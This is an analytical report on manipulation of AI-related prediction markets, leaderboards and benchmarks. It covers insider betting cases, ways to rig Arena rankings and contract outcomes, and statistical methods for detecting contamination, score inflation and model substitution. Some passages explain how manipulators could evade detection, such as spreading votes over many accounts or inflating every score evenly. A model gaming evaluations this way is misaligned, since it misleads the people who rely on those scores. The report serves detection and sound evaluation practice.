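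Contracts on AI may not meet the conditions for this. The honest traders need enough money, and in the example the correction ties up almost twice as much as the manipulator spent. They also need a way to find out the truth, and if only a few managers know a launch date, outsiders can't discover it by doing more research. Traders who see a large purchase may also suspect that an insider made it, in which case they will copy it instead of betting against it.

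Early experiments gave mixed results. In a study published in 1998, the economist Colin Camerer bet on randomly chosen horses at racetracks, where the odds depend on how much money people have bet on each horse. Rasooly and Rozzi report that he cancelled the bets after about 12 minutes and that their effect seems to have vanished within about 20. The fast recovery is encouraging, but cancelling the bets would have undone part of the effect. Racetrack bettors also see similar races repeatedly, so they may broadly agree on what the odds should be.

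Some laboratory markets did much worse. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, describe a 2013 experiment by Deck, Lin and Porter in which prices carried no information once manipulators took part. Inexperienced observers who relied on those prices tended to make forecasts in the wrong direction.

Real attempts to manipulate prices are hard to learn from, because nobody knows what the price would otherwise have been. Before the 1999 state election in Berlin, for example, a party openly called on its supporters to push up its price in a political market. Even if the price rose afterwards, the party might have been gaining support anyway.

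### Random bets in 817 markets

Rasooly and Rozzi avoided this problem by assigning markets to groups at random. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they assigned each of 817 Manifold markets, many of them about AI, to one of three groups with equal probability. They bought Yes shares in one group until each price rose by five percentage points, bought No shares in another until each price fell by five points, and left the third alone. Because the assignment was random, any lasting difference in average prices between the groups came from the bets.

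Rasooly and Rozzi found that the gap between the Yes and No groups shrank from ten points at the start to 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. Other traders partly corrected the prices, and more than half of that correction came in the first week.

Some markets recovered faster than others:

| Kind of market | Share of the push reversed after a week | Share reversed in the other markets |
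|---|---|---|
| Some trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% |
| Same question also on Metaculus | 47% | 23% |
| Number of traders at or above the median | 33% | 17% |
| Total trading volume at or above the median | 31% | 19% |

Only the difference for recent trading is statistically significant at the 5% level. The experimenters also didn't assign these features at random, so a busy market may resist for some other reason, such as an easier question. Still, the pattern fits their theoretical model. In its simulations, 11 traders with widely spread opinions reversed about 40% of a five-point push, and larger groups reversed more. Traders who treated the market price as the best available estimate reversed none of it. A forecast on Metaculus probably helps because it gives traders an estimate other than the market price.

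The markets were small, with 27 traders on average, and the experimenters left out any that would have cost more than 200 mana (two dollars at the exchange rate of the time) to move. Results from such small play-money markets aren't good evidence about a market with millions of dollars at stake.

A follow-up experiment addressed part of this objection. In late 2024 Manifold introduced a second currency that users could exchange for dollars at about one to one. Rasooly and Rozzi calculated that 110 markets would give them an 80% chance of detecting a four-point gap after a week. From December 2024 to February 2025, they pushed prices up or down by four points in 110 markets, spending $15.72 on a typical market and $1,729 in total. Manifold then closed the real-money markets, which cut the data to six days for part of the sample, but the markets they had pushed up had a higher average price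 on every recorded day. In markets with recent trading, people reversed 43% of the push with real money and 51% with mana, so using dollars made no clear difference.

Neither experiment shows how a very large market would respond. More traders would be watching, but correcting the price would take far more money. Rasooly and Rozzi expect a price change of the same size to last longer in such a market, both because of that expense and because traders may take an expensive purchase as a sign that the buyer knows something. They haven't tested this. They also made only one trade in each market, while a manipulator could keep buying.

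### When people only suspect manipulation

A price can also lose its value as information because people stop believing it. Choo and colleagues studied this in a laboratory market with eight traders and four managers. One of three equally likely states of the world was true. Half the traders learned that one state was false and the other half learned that another was false, so together they had enough information to identify the true one. They traded a share for each state, and then the managers, who saw only the prices, voted on a policy.

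A policy that matched the true state earned each manager 400 units, and a policy that didn't match cost 400. Keeping the status quo earned 100. A manager should therefore vote for a policy only if its chance of being right is at least 62.5%, because

400 × 0.625 − 400 × 0.375 = 100

In some rounds, two of the traders earned 1,000 units if the managers chose a particular wrong policy. In half the sessions, everyone knew whether these manipulators were present. In the other half, the managers and the other traders knew only that there was a 50% chance that manipulators were present.

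Without manipulators, the true state had the highest price in more than 90% of markets, even when people suspected manipulation. But the suspicious managers often ignored the price or voted against it, and gave up 37% of what they could have earned from the policy. With manipulators, the true state had the highest price in 75% of markets when everyone knew about them and in 68% when they didn't. Following the price would still have earned more than the status quo, about 200 and 144 units on average respectively, but the managers did worse than if they had ignored the market.

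A company that dislikes an accurate forecast may therefore be able to get policymakers to disregard it without moving the price, by persuading them that someone has rigged the market. The managers in the experiment were playing a game and had four votes among them, so the size of the effect could be quite different in a ministry or a boardroom.

### Bets on Google's search data and OpenAI's launches

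The best-documented case of suspected insider trading at an AI developer involves bets on search rankings, not AI models. In May 2026 federal prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. They allege that he used confidential data to bet on Google's list of the most-searched people of 2025, risking about $2.75 million on Polymarket between October 15 and December 4 and making about $1.2 million (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*).

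Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Prosecutors issue Google insider trading charges*, reports that he allegedly first backed the rapper Kendrick Lamar, then switched to the singer D4vd when D4vd took the lead in the internal data. Insurance Journal's *Google Engineer Charged With Insider Trading on Polymarket* (2026) adds that the market had put D4vd's chance of finishing first near zero. A share that cheap would have returned many times its cost, but the alleged profit was only about 44% of the money risked, so much of the money probably went into safer bets, such as No shares on people who were not going to make the list.

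Google said that any of its employees could have opened the material. A company that wants to prevent such bets therefore has to consider far more people than its executives and the team preparing an announcement.

The evidence is thinner for AI releases. OpenAI dismissed an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets, according to Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026), but did not disclose the person's name or details of the trades. Separately, the analytics firm Unusual Whales identified 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts, all on events connected with OpenAI. In the most striking case, 13 new accounts bet more than $309,000 in the hours before OpenAI presented its web browser.

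One would expect insiders who wanted to stay hidden to place large, well-timed bets from new accounts. But some new accounts will win big by luck or because their owners noticed a public leak, and an analyst who looks for suspicious winners will find these too. Judging the pattern also requires knowing how many new accounts placed similar bets and lost.

### Where the case against the Google engineer stands

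Spagnuolo's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges in September 2026. According to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026), in the motion they don't outright deny that he profited from internal information, but argue that the bets were ordinary gambling and not swaps, a kind of financial contract that American commodities law covers. They also argue that the United States has no authority over an Italian in Zurich who used a foreign platform, and that the information had no commercial value to Google.

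Two later rulings in other cases point in different directions:

- In October, a judge in the same district refused to dismiss charges against a soldier accused of using military secrets to bet on events in Venezuela. Steptoe's *Are Geopolitical Event Contracts "Swaps"?* (2026) explains that the judge left the question in the title for later. She did rule that the secrets were property because of their value to the military, which may help the prosecutors answer the claim that Google's data were worthless.
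- In November, another judge in the district found that a company's sports contracts were not swaps, because the events had no associated financial, economic or commercial consequence in the sense of the law. The Block's *New York federal judge denies Novig's injunction bid* (2026) notes that this was a ruling on a preliminary injunction. Spagnuolo can argue that a list of popular searches is no more commercial than a football match.

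Contracts on AI launches seem to fit the law more easily than either of these, because a major release can affect the revenue and share prices of several companies.

The law may also treat a developer differently from its employees. National Law Review's *Insider Trading in Prediction Markets* explains that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American regulator, relies on the theory of misappropriation, which requires that the trader broke a duty to the source of the information. An engineer who bets on the employer's secret launch date breaks such a duty. A company that made the same bet would be trading on its own information, which is not insider trading if it breaches no such duty. The company could still face action by the regulator or break a market's rules. One of the CFTC's first four cases concerns a former public official's own attendance at the State of the Union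 address, and since March 2026 Polymarket's rules have forbidden bets by anyone who can influence the outcome.

### Do insiders make the price more accurate?

The argument for insider trading is that when a price is wrong and an insider buys until it is right, everyone who reads it gets a better forecast. The legal scholar Henry Manne made this argument for company shares in the 1960s, and it seems stronger for prediction markets, whose main public benefit is the forecast. Polymarket's price for D4vd was near zero, which badly misinformed readers, and someone with Google's data could have corrected it weeks before the announcement.

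How much the public gains depends on when the insider trades. A purchase a few hours before a launch improves the forecast for only a few hours. Inside information can also be wrong for a while, as with the alleged early bets on Kendrick Lamar.

The main accuracy objection to insider trading is that it drives other people away. Suppose an event has a 20% chance and a dealer stands ready to buy and sell Yes shares. One trader in ten knows the outcome, and the rest buy or sell at random. The dealer will lose money to the insiders, so to break even it has to sell at about 23 cents and buy at 17. If half the traders are insiders, it has to sell at about 43 cents and buy at 8. Each trade is now more informative, but an outsider with useful public evidence may no longer find it worthwhile to trade.

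It is hard to defend a general claim that insiders help or harm accuracy, because their effect depends on the contract. If outsiders leave a market on next week's launch, accuracy may not suffer much, since the insiders know the answer and the outsiders are guessing. But nobody inside a company knows what AI will be able to do in 2030, and a market on that question needs a wide range of opinions.

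Insiders also make it easier to manipulate the price. If traders have learned that sudden large purchases before OpenAI launches often turn out to be right, a manipulator can make a similar purchase and expect others to buy too. The effects of manipulation lasted longest under this condition in Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations.

One objection to insider trading would hold even if it made prices more accurate. David Miller, the CFTC's head of enforcement, rejects the idea that it is a victimless crime and says the victims are the people whose information was stolen.

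### Betting on who is first in a ranking

Some contracts on which company has the best AI model settle according to Arena's text ranking. A developer can influence the outcome of these contracts in several ways, and anyone who can decide the outcome doesn't have to predict it.

A hypothetical contract pays one dollar if a company has the top-rated model at noon on December 31. The company's model is two points behind the leader, and each model has 10,000 votes. With that lead, the leader can expect to win 50.3% of votes between the two, an advantage no user would notice. Yet the contract pays nothing if the gap remains and one dollar if the company's model overtakes the leader.

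If each model receives another 2,000 votes before the deadline, chance alone will reverse the two-point lead about one time in six. About 60 rigged wins for the second-place model would also close the gap, if they got past Arena's filters. Someone who bought 100,000 shares at 30 cents would gain $70,000 if the lead reversed and lose $30,000 if it didn't. The contract therefore gives people who don't work for any developer a reason to interfere with the ranking.

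A developer can also enter more models. In the earlier example of ten equally good models, entering five copies of its model instead of one would raise the value of a contract on the developer from 10 cents to 36 without the developer building a better model.

A developer has the most control over the outcome through the release date. A model launched on December 20 may collect enough votes to enter Arena's ranking in time for the December contract, but one launched on January 3 can't. The developer can even more easily decide a contract that depends only on whether a model is released by a certain day. It can move the date for any reason, and outsiders can rarely tell whether it delayed a release for safety testing or to win a bet.

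A large company has little reason to do this for the winnings, because a few days of lost sales would probably cost it more. The temptation is greater for an employee who can hold up an approval for three days, because they could make more than a year's salary and would bear almost none of the company's loss. Arena's staff are in a similar position. The site has corrected ratings several times this year for legitimate reasons, and a correction published just before noon on December 31 could decide the contract's outcome.

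### Contract terms that leave less to control

Most of these opportunities exist because the contract settles on a single reading of a ranking. A contract could instead use the average rating over the last 30 days. An extra two points on the final day would then add less than 0.1 points to the average. Averaging works less well against votes rigged early in the month, because they stay in the rating. Settling on the ranking at a random time in the period, chosen after the period ends, would have a similar effect, since a manipulator would have to keep the model in first place throughout.

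The payment could also depend on the size of the lead. For instance, a contract comparing two companies might pay 50 cents for a tie, 2.5 cents more for each point a company leads by, up to a dollar at 20 points, and 2.5 cents less for each point it trails by. Closing a two-point gap would be worth five cents per share. The price would be a better guide to how far ahead the company is, but it would no longer be the probability that the company is first, which some readers want to know.

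Other contract terms address particular ways a developer could influence the result. The contract can name the exact leaderboard and specify whether the style adjustment applies, which would have mattered for the experimental version of Llama 4. It can count only models that entered the ranking at least two weeks before the reading. This prevents a last-minute entry from deciding the result, but a developer can still plan around the earlier date. The contract can also specify what happens if the site corrects a rating after the deadline.

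A ban on trading by the staff of developers and of the ranking site addresses the motive directly, but enforcing it requires knowing who the market's customers are. Insurance Journal reports that Polymarket's main offshore business sometimes lets people register without an identity check. Limits on how much one person can bet have the same weakness, because someone with ten accounts can bet ten times the limit. Even a perfectly enforced ban would not stop a developer that holds no shares from deciding the contract by rushing out a model to be first on December 31 for the publicity.

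## Detecting one actor's influence in the data

Contract terms and trading bans make manipulation less attractive, but someone still has to detect it when it happens. Outsiders can rarely see a developer's training records or its employees' trading accounts, so they usually have to rely on published scores, votes, forecasts and prices, and on the model's responses to their queries.

### Leaving one actor out

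The simplest check is to remove everything one developer contributed, calculate the aggregate again and see what changes. This requires the separate inputs and a label showing whose each one is. For a mean, the effect takes one line:

change in the mean = actor's share of the inputs × (actor's average − everyone else's average)

If five forecasts out of a hundred are 40 points above the rest, they raise the mean by two points. Simple arithmetic like this doesn't work for a Bradley-Terry ranking, because every rating depends on the others. To measure one developer's influence, the analyst has to fit the ratings again without that developer's data.

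Removing votes shifts any ranking a little, so the analyst should also remove the same number of votes at random and compare the results. Fleisig and colleagues made this comparison for single models as well as for families. In their data, 42% of models ranked at least one place higher because one particular other model was present. For 38% of models, the effect was larger than random removals could produce. The presence of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had the most battles, raised six other models by one to three places.

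Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, look for the few votes on which a ranking depends most. Every vote starts with a weight of 1. Dropping a vote sets its weight to 0, adding one gives a new vote a weight of 1, and flipping one reverses the winner. Refitting the ranking for every possible change would take too long, so they estimate each vote's effect from a single fit:

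change in the ratings per unit of a vote's weight = −H⁻¹ × g

Here g is the vote's gradient, the direction and strength of its pull on the two models' ratings. H is a matrix that measures how tightly all the votes together constrain the ratings. The software picks votes one at a time, starting with the most influential, then refits the ranking to check the result.

The strength of the pull is the difference between the outcome and the predicted probability. If a model has an 85% chance of beating a weaker one, a win has a pull of 0.15 and a loss has a pull of 0.85, so upsets have the strongest pull. The table shows how few well-chosen changes gave several data sets a new leader. The search stopped once it had changed 5% of the data.

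| Data | Comparisons | Flips | Drops | Additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judges | 49,938 | 6 | 9 | 21 |
| Vision Arena | 29,849 | 25 | 50 | No change |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 12 | 179 | No change |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 3,355 | 46 | 92 | No change |
| NBA basketball games | 109,892 | 15 | 24 | 55 |

The framework builds on *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025), which found that deleting two Chatbot Arena votes put a different version of GPT-4 in first place. In both votes the new leader had lost to a much weaker model. The prompts were ordinary requests, one about packaging Python code and the other for C++ project ideas.

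These counts are less alarming than they sound, because the top two models were nearly tied and the software searched tens of thousands of votes for the handful that mattered. Thirty changes chosen at random barely affected the ranking. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also tried a stricter criterion, which required the lower model to overtake the higher one by more than the margin of error. Meeting it took 13 times as many changes on average. Reversing 22nd and 23rd place in the human Arena votes, for example, took 12 flips instead of one.

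A low count therefore shows that a ranking would be easy to move, but it is no evidence that anyone has moved it. Oyarhoseini and colleagues recommend responding with more data or more cautious reporting rather than treating the votes as invalid. Leaving an actor out also fails when that actor's votes aren't labeled, as when employees vote without logging in.

### A score out of line with the others

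Models that score high on one test tend to score high on others, so an analyst can predict a model's score on one test from its other scores and notice when the actual score is far above the prediction. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) examined an 84 × 133 table of public scores and found that two underlying dimensions account for most of the variation.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted the S-shaped curve behind Epoch AI's index to 1,324 scores of 179 models. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the predictions explained 71% of the variation on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted and Gemini models scored higher. Ho and colleagues take these residuals, the differences between actual and predicted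 scores, as weak evidence that the companies specialise. Leaked answers could produce the same residuals on the coding test.

Chance also produces large residuals when there are many scores to check. Suppose an analyst looks at 40 models on 20 tests, which makes 800 pairs, and investigates every score more than three standard deviations above its prediction. If the errors follow a bell curve, each honest score has a 0.135% chance of crossing that line:

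expected false alarms = 800 × 0.00135 = 1.08

So about one false alarm is likely even if every developer is honest. A higher threshold prevents this but misses more real cases. The next table assumes that predictions have a standard deviation of five points.

| Threshold | Expected false alarms | Chance of at least one | Chance of catching a 10-point inflation | Chance of catching a 20-point inflation |
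|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 18 | Nearly 100% | 50% | 98% |
| 3 standard deviations | 1.1 | 66% | 16% | 84% |
| 3.84 standard deviations | 0.05 | 5% | 3% | 56% |

Real errors probably don't follow a bell curve. If extreme errors are somewhat more common (as in a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom), the threshold of three produces about five false alarms instead of one. Errors also come in groups, since a model that specialises in coding will beat its predicted scores on several coding tests at once, even without inflation. Changing the agent software can move a score by 15 points, which also looks just like inflation.

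A developer that inflates many scores is harder to catch than one that inflates a single score. If it adds ten points on one test of four, its scores on the other three can still be used to predict what it should have scored on that test. Adding ten points on all four raises the predictions along with the scores, so no score looks unusual.

In *DualEval*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to individual questions. Their software estimates how hard each question is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, then flags any model that does much better on a question than its ability suggests. They tested it on 18 models after adding artificial contamination to the results. Its AUROC, the chance that it rates a contaminated case as more suspicious than a clean one, was above 0.995 for questions with a right answer and between 0.93 and 0.98 for arena prompts. Guessing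 would score 0.5 and a perfect detector would score 1.

Those results depend on fitting the software to clean data first, and an outside analyst may have only contaminated data. Testing so many question-model pairs also produces many false alarms. The coding part alone has 600 questions and 18 models, or 10,800 pairs, so a false-alarm rate of 1% would flag about 108 clean pairs.

### Fresh, reordered and reworded questions

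A suspicious score can be a reason to test directly for contamination, which means that test questions were in the training data. One test compares a model's score on the public questions with its score on new questions of the same difficulty. *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of Thai legal questions, cites GSM1k, a private remake of a public arithmetic test, on which several model families scored up to 13% lower than on the original.

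NitiBench+ has this comparison built in. Of its 1,670 questions, 498 are public, 500 form a hidden test set and 672 are in reserve in case the hidden ones leak. Its developers treat a public score far ahead of the hidden one as proof that a model has seen the public questions. The gap has to be fairly large for that. For a model that answers 70% of questions correctly, and with about 500 questions in each set, its standard error is

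√(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 500) = 0.029

or 2.9 percentage points, so a gap of five points could easily be luck. If every model has a similar gap, the new questions are probably just harder. The comparison can also miss real contamination. Training on reworded MuSR questions also raised scores on the unseen half of that test, and a model like that would do well on fresh questions too.

Another test uses the order of the questions. The published order is usually arbitrary, so a model that has never seen the file should give it no higher probability than a shuffled version. Such a model has only a 1% chance of giving the published order a higher probability than all of 99 random shuffles. The test requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide, and it doesn't work if the developer shuffled the questions before training.

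Rewording the questions exposed the small models that had memorised MATH, as their scores collapsed. A model trained on many different wordings could pass.

### Signs of memorisation

An analyst can also give a model the first part of a question and see whether it reproduces the rest. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) tests how reliable this is with seven open-weight models and 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 AIME competitions. Most of the models could not have seen these problems, and none could have seen the 2026 ones.

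None of the models completed an AIME problem word for word when given the first 60% of it. Given the first 80%, they did so in 8.6% of cases, or 6.2% for the 2026 problems alone. Many AIME problems end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which a model can guess without having seen the problem. Short endings were also easier to reproduce on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. With a looser standard for a match, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reproduced 31.5% of endings of up to eight words but only 5.5% of those with at least 25.

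Anand's best remedy is to give the same problems to models from other families. If those models can also complete a problem, its ending is probably predictable. Discounting such problems cut the share of suspicious MATH-500 problems from 22.6% to 11.4% for the Qwen model and from 8.0% to 1.6% for Olmo 3. The remaining difference between the two models is good evidence of something specific to Qwen2.5.

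Anand's test can also miss contamination. An earlier study found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems exactly. DeepSeek trained this model further, and the resulting model showed almost no sign of memorisation in Anand's test. It may have lost the ability to reproduce the problems while keeping some of the benefit of having seen them, though Anand doesn't claim to have proved this.

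### How often contamination tests are wrong

Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried three leading statistical methods on 25 models. Only 201 of 335 results were correct, or 60%, and the errors went both ways:

- LLM Dataset Inference checks whether a model finds a suspect set of texts more familiar than a set it has never seen. It wrongly indicated that all three sizes of OLMo 2 had trained on the training questions of MMLU and DROP, probably because those questions differ in style or difficulty from the test questions used for comparison. It also failed to detect that any of the seven medical models had trained on the questions of MedQA.
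- Post-Hoc Dataset Inference generates its own comparison texts. With only 2,000 documents to learn from, it produced unrealistic ones, and it got 12 of 32 results right in the first experiment. With far more data it got 23 right.
- CoDeC measures whether seeing other examples from a data set makes a model less confident. In the first experiment it flagged every set the models had trained on, but also every matching set they hadn't.

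Most of these developers had not tried to hide what they trained on. Deliberate contamination is harder to find. For *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) contaminated models on purpose and tested ten detection methods. In one case, the contamination raised scores by an average of almost nine points across six benchmarks. Some methods could detect contamination under favourable conditions, but in other experiments nearly all the methods did about as well as guessing.

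Methods based on a model's internal activity may not solve this. *Excess Separability* (2026) cites a published test of this kind that reached an AUROC of only 0.54 for items the model had seen once and 0.52 for items it had seen twice.

A test that finds nothing may simply have had too few questions. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a formula for the number needed for an 80% chance of detection with a 5% false-alarm rate:

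questions needed ≈ (2.486 / (share of questions seen × separation))²

Separation is the average difference between seen and unseen questions on the detector's scale, measured in standard deviations. With a separation of 0.5, the analyst needs about 25 questions if the model has seen the whole test. If it has seen only a tenth of the test, the analyst needs about 2,470, more than many benchmarks contain. The formula behind these estimates gave too small a number in all nine experiments that passed their validity checks, typically about 60% of the number of questions needed.

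Shihab and colleagues also found that, in a small model, the signal was strongest when exact copies had leaked, weaker for paraphrases, and absent when the model had seen only the answers. A result of "no evidence of contamination" therefore means little unless the analyst also reports how likely the test was to detect a leak.

A positive result can also be wrong. Suppose ten of 100 models have trained on a test, and a detector catches 60% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the other 90. It will flag six contaminated models and nine clean ones.

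### Is the tested model the one on sale?

The Llama 4 case came to light because the tested version had a different name from the released one. When the names match, an analyst can send the same prompts to both services and compare the answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, count the positions at which two answers contain the same token (a word or part of a word), then calculate

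distance = average match within service A + average match within service B − 2 × average match between A and B

If answers from the same service match at 20 of 50 positions on average, and answers from different services match at 15, the distance is 20 + 20 − (2 × 15) = 10. For identical models, the distance should be close to zero. To see whether a distance could be due to chance, the analyst shuffles the answers between the two services many times and recalculates the distance each time.

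Gao and colleagues' test detected a typical alteration of a model 77% of the time, using 250 answers per service (an average of ten to each of 25 prompts). The alterations included storing the model's parameters less precisely to save money. The test almost always detected the substitution of a completely different model, but only about three times in four when both models were from the Llama family. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in 2024, at less than a dollar each, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published.

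A service could also send only some requests to another model. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for this that needs the advertised model's weights. It measures how unlikely each answer would be from that model, adjusts for a general shift caused by the service's settings, and counts the answers that are still unusually unlikely. On 26 apparently honest services, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 7%. When a tenth of the answers came from another model, 200 requests gave at least a 69% chance of detection in 13 of 16 cases. In one of the other three, the substitute was an earlier release of the same model, and the test detected nothing under ordinary settings, even with 400 requests. With short answers and fixed settings, 400 requests gave a 71% chance of detecting the same substitute.

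Closed models have no public weights, so the analyst needs a trusted reference service for comparison. *KBF* (2026) compares a reseller's service with the developer's official one, using questions near the edge of what the model knows. This can expose a dishonest reseller, but not a developer whose own service differs from the version it submitted for testing.

Collecting answers from an arena is even harder. If a model takes part in 2% of battles, an outsider has to open about 12,500 battles to see 250 of its answers. The site could run the comparison in minutes.

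Differences between a test version and the final product are common and often harmless. In August 2026, researchers correctly attributed an anonymous model called Ox Alpha to the Chinese company Zhipu AI three days before the company confirmed it. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) reports that this preview accepted about 1.05 million tokens of text and the released model 1.31 million.

Services also change after release. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes substitution, in which a provider swaps one model for another, from drift, in which nominally the same model behaves differently because its configuration has changed. A statistical test can show that two sets of answers differ, but not whether substitution or drift caused the difference.

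*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offer dated or numbered versions, but none publishes enough for an outsider to confirm that the model now answering requests is the one that underwent the safety evaluation. DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for several models in succession. Six of the nine companies have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could discourage outside tests.

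### Unusual voters, prompts and trades

To find suspicious voters, a site can compare each person's votes with what the ratings predict. Suppose someone votes in 40 battles between a model and equally strong rivals and chooses that model 34 times instead of the expected 20. An honest voter with no preference would choose it that often about four times in a million. Among 100,000 honest voters with records this long, the chance that at least one would do so is about one in three, so such a record justifies an investigation but doesn't prove manipulation.

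Short voting records are much less informative. Someone who votes in ten such battles has about a one in 1,000 chance of choosing the same model every time, so about 98 of 100,000 honest voters would do so. A manipulator who casts 3,000 votes from 300 accounts, ten from each, could be hard to distinguish from these voters. The calculation also assumes that voters have no consistent taste, but many people prefer a particular style.

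A site could use the perturbation method to include battles between other models. It would estimate how much each vote helps a given model and add up the effects for each voter. Honest votes should help the model about as often as they hurt it. Fleisig and colleagues propose looking for voters whose choices always benefit one model, but point out that this fails if a group shares the work or each person manipulates only some votes.

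A site can look for one actor's influence on its prompts by tracking changes in their mix. If the number of Hungarian prompts jumps from the usual 20 in every 10,000 to 140, chance can't plausibly explain the increase, but a news report about the site in Hungary could. The site can recalculate the ranking without the extra prompts to see who gained from them, but the beneficiary may have had nothing to do with them. An attacker can also choose a category that is less visible than a language, such as prompts that combine mathematics with creative writing.

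Market analysts look for new accounts, improbable winning streaks and large bets placed just before an announcement. If prices are fair, an account that buys five unrelated contracts at 20 cents each has a 0.032% chance of winning all five. Among 50,000 accounts making five such bets, about 16 will win them all without any inside information. The 60 accounts that Unusual Whales flagged for bets on OpenAI may also have been lucky rather than informed.

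### From an unusual pattern to an intention

A combined score can be fragile even when none of the scores in it is anomalous. Anomalous scores can also occur when everyone has followed the rules. Some checks can take an investigation further than others.

| Check | What it can show | What would show a broken procedure | Innocent causes that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalculation without one actor | The aggregate is fragile or depends on that actor | Nothing in this check alone | Near-ties, or a model with many battles |
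| Prediction from other scores | The score is anomalous | Test records with forbidden settings | Specialisation, different software, chance |
| Contamination tests | The score is anomalous, or the model has probably seen the questions | A rule against training on them, plus strong evidence of exposure | Accidental copying, predictable wording |
| Identity tests | Two services give different answers | A rule that the tested and released models must match | An update, or a host's settings |
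| Votes, prompts and trades | The pattern is anomalous | Proof that one person used many accounts, or traded despite a ban | Shared taste, news, a public leak, luck |

Proving that someone broke a procedure therefore takes a clear rule as well as data. Proving an intention to deceive takes more again, because deliberate and accidental actions often leave the same traces. Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change an analyst's mind:

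odds of intent afterwards = odds before × (chance of the evidence if deliberate / chance of the evidence if accidental)

Suppose a developer has trained a model on a test, and an analyst puts the chance that this was deliberate at 20%. If a memorisation test would come out positive in 90% of deliberate cases and 80% of accidental ones, a positive result raises the chance of intent only to 22%. A message telling staff to add the answers to the training data might be 100 times as likely if the contamination was deliberate, and finding one would raise the chance from 20% to 96%.

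Statistical evidence of intent can be stronger when an innocent process is unlikely to produce the pattern. If 300 accounts opened within the same hour all vote against one model's closest rivals, someone has almost certainly coordinated them. But the votes don't identify the coordinator, who could be the developer, a trader with a bet on the ranking, or a competitor that wants the developer to look guilty.

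The company suspected of contamination usually has the best evidence about it. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) notes that nobody can certify a test as uncontaminated when it is released, because contamination happens later, in a particular training run. Whoever publishes the score can best disclose what happened in that run.

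## Repairing an aggregate: corrections, hidden tests, disclosure rules and audits

An operator who finds a distorted score often has to decide what to do with it without knowing who distorted it or why. The mildest response is to leave the score in place with a warning. That is quick and easy to reverse, but any average that includes the score stays wrong. Deleting the score can create a new error. Suppose every model scores about 90 on one test and 60 on the others. If the operator deletes that test's result for one model only, that model's average falls below the others' only because a test is missing. Leaving the test out for every model until a rerun is ready is fairer.

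Operators need to decide in advance when to rerun a test and which score to count. If the operator repeats a disputed run and keeps the higher score, luck alone raises the result, as it does when a developer tests two variants and publishes the better one. Rerunning tests only when a developer complains also biases scores upward, because developers rarely complain about scores that are too high.

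In a Bradley-Terry ranking or Epoch AI's index, one correction can change other models' scores too, so the operator has to recompute the whole table, including past rankings that people still cite. The old versions should stay available, since a forecast or contract may have been based on them, and a notice should give the date, the old and new values and the reason. If too much of a test is faulty, the operator can only retire it.

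### How OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench gives a model real bug reports from open-source Python projects and grades its fixes with tests hidden from the model. In 2024, OpenAI had 1,699 of these problems each reviewed by three experts and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Companies used SWE-bench Verified scores in launch announcements for the next year and a half.

On February 23, 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting the score and urged other developers to do the same. It had audited 138 problems, with at least six software engineers reviewing each, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

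| Fault | Share of the 138 | Problems | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests demand a detail the task never mentions | 35.5% | 49 | The fix must contain a function with one particular name |
| Tests check for extra features | 18.8% | 26 | The task describes one bug, but the tests cover three |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 | – |

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because its o3 model had failed to solve them consistently in 64 attempts. Faulty problems are likely to be among those. The audit found faults in 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16.4%. If no model could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so there was little room left to measure further progress.

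OpenAI also found contamination. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns, and all three could reproduce parts of some original fixes or task descriptions. OpenAI published striking examples but no count of how often this happened. Contamination and faulty tests make each other worse, because a model that remembers the original fix has a large advantage when the tests require a function name that the task doesn't mention. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning drew on release notes that described the missing detail.

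OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) also moved its public dashboard to that test. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after five months, when it estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the test's 731 public tasks were broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while human engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken.

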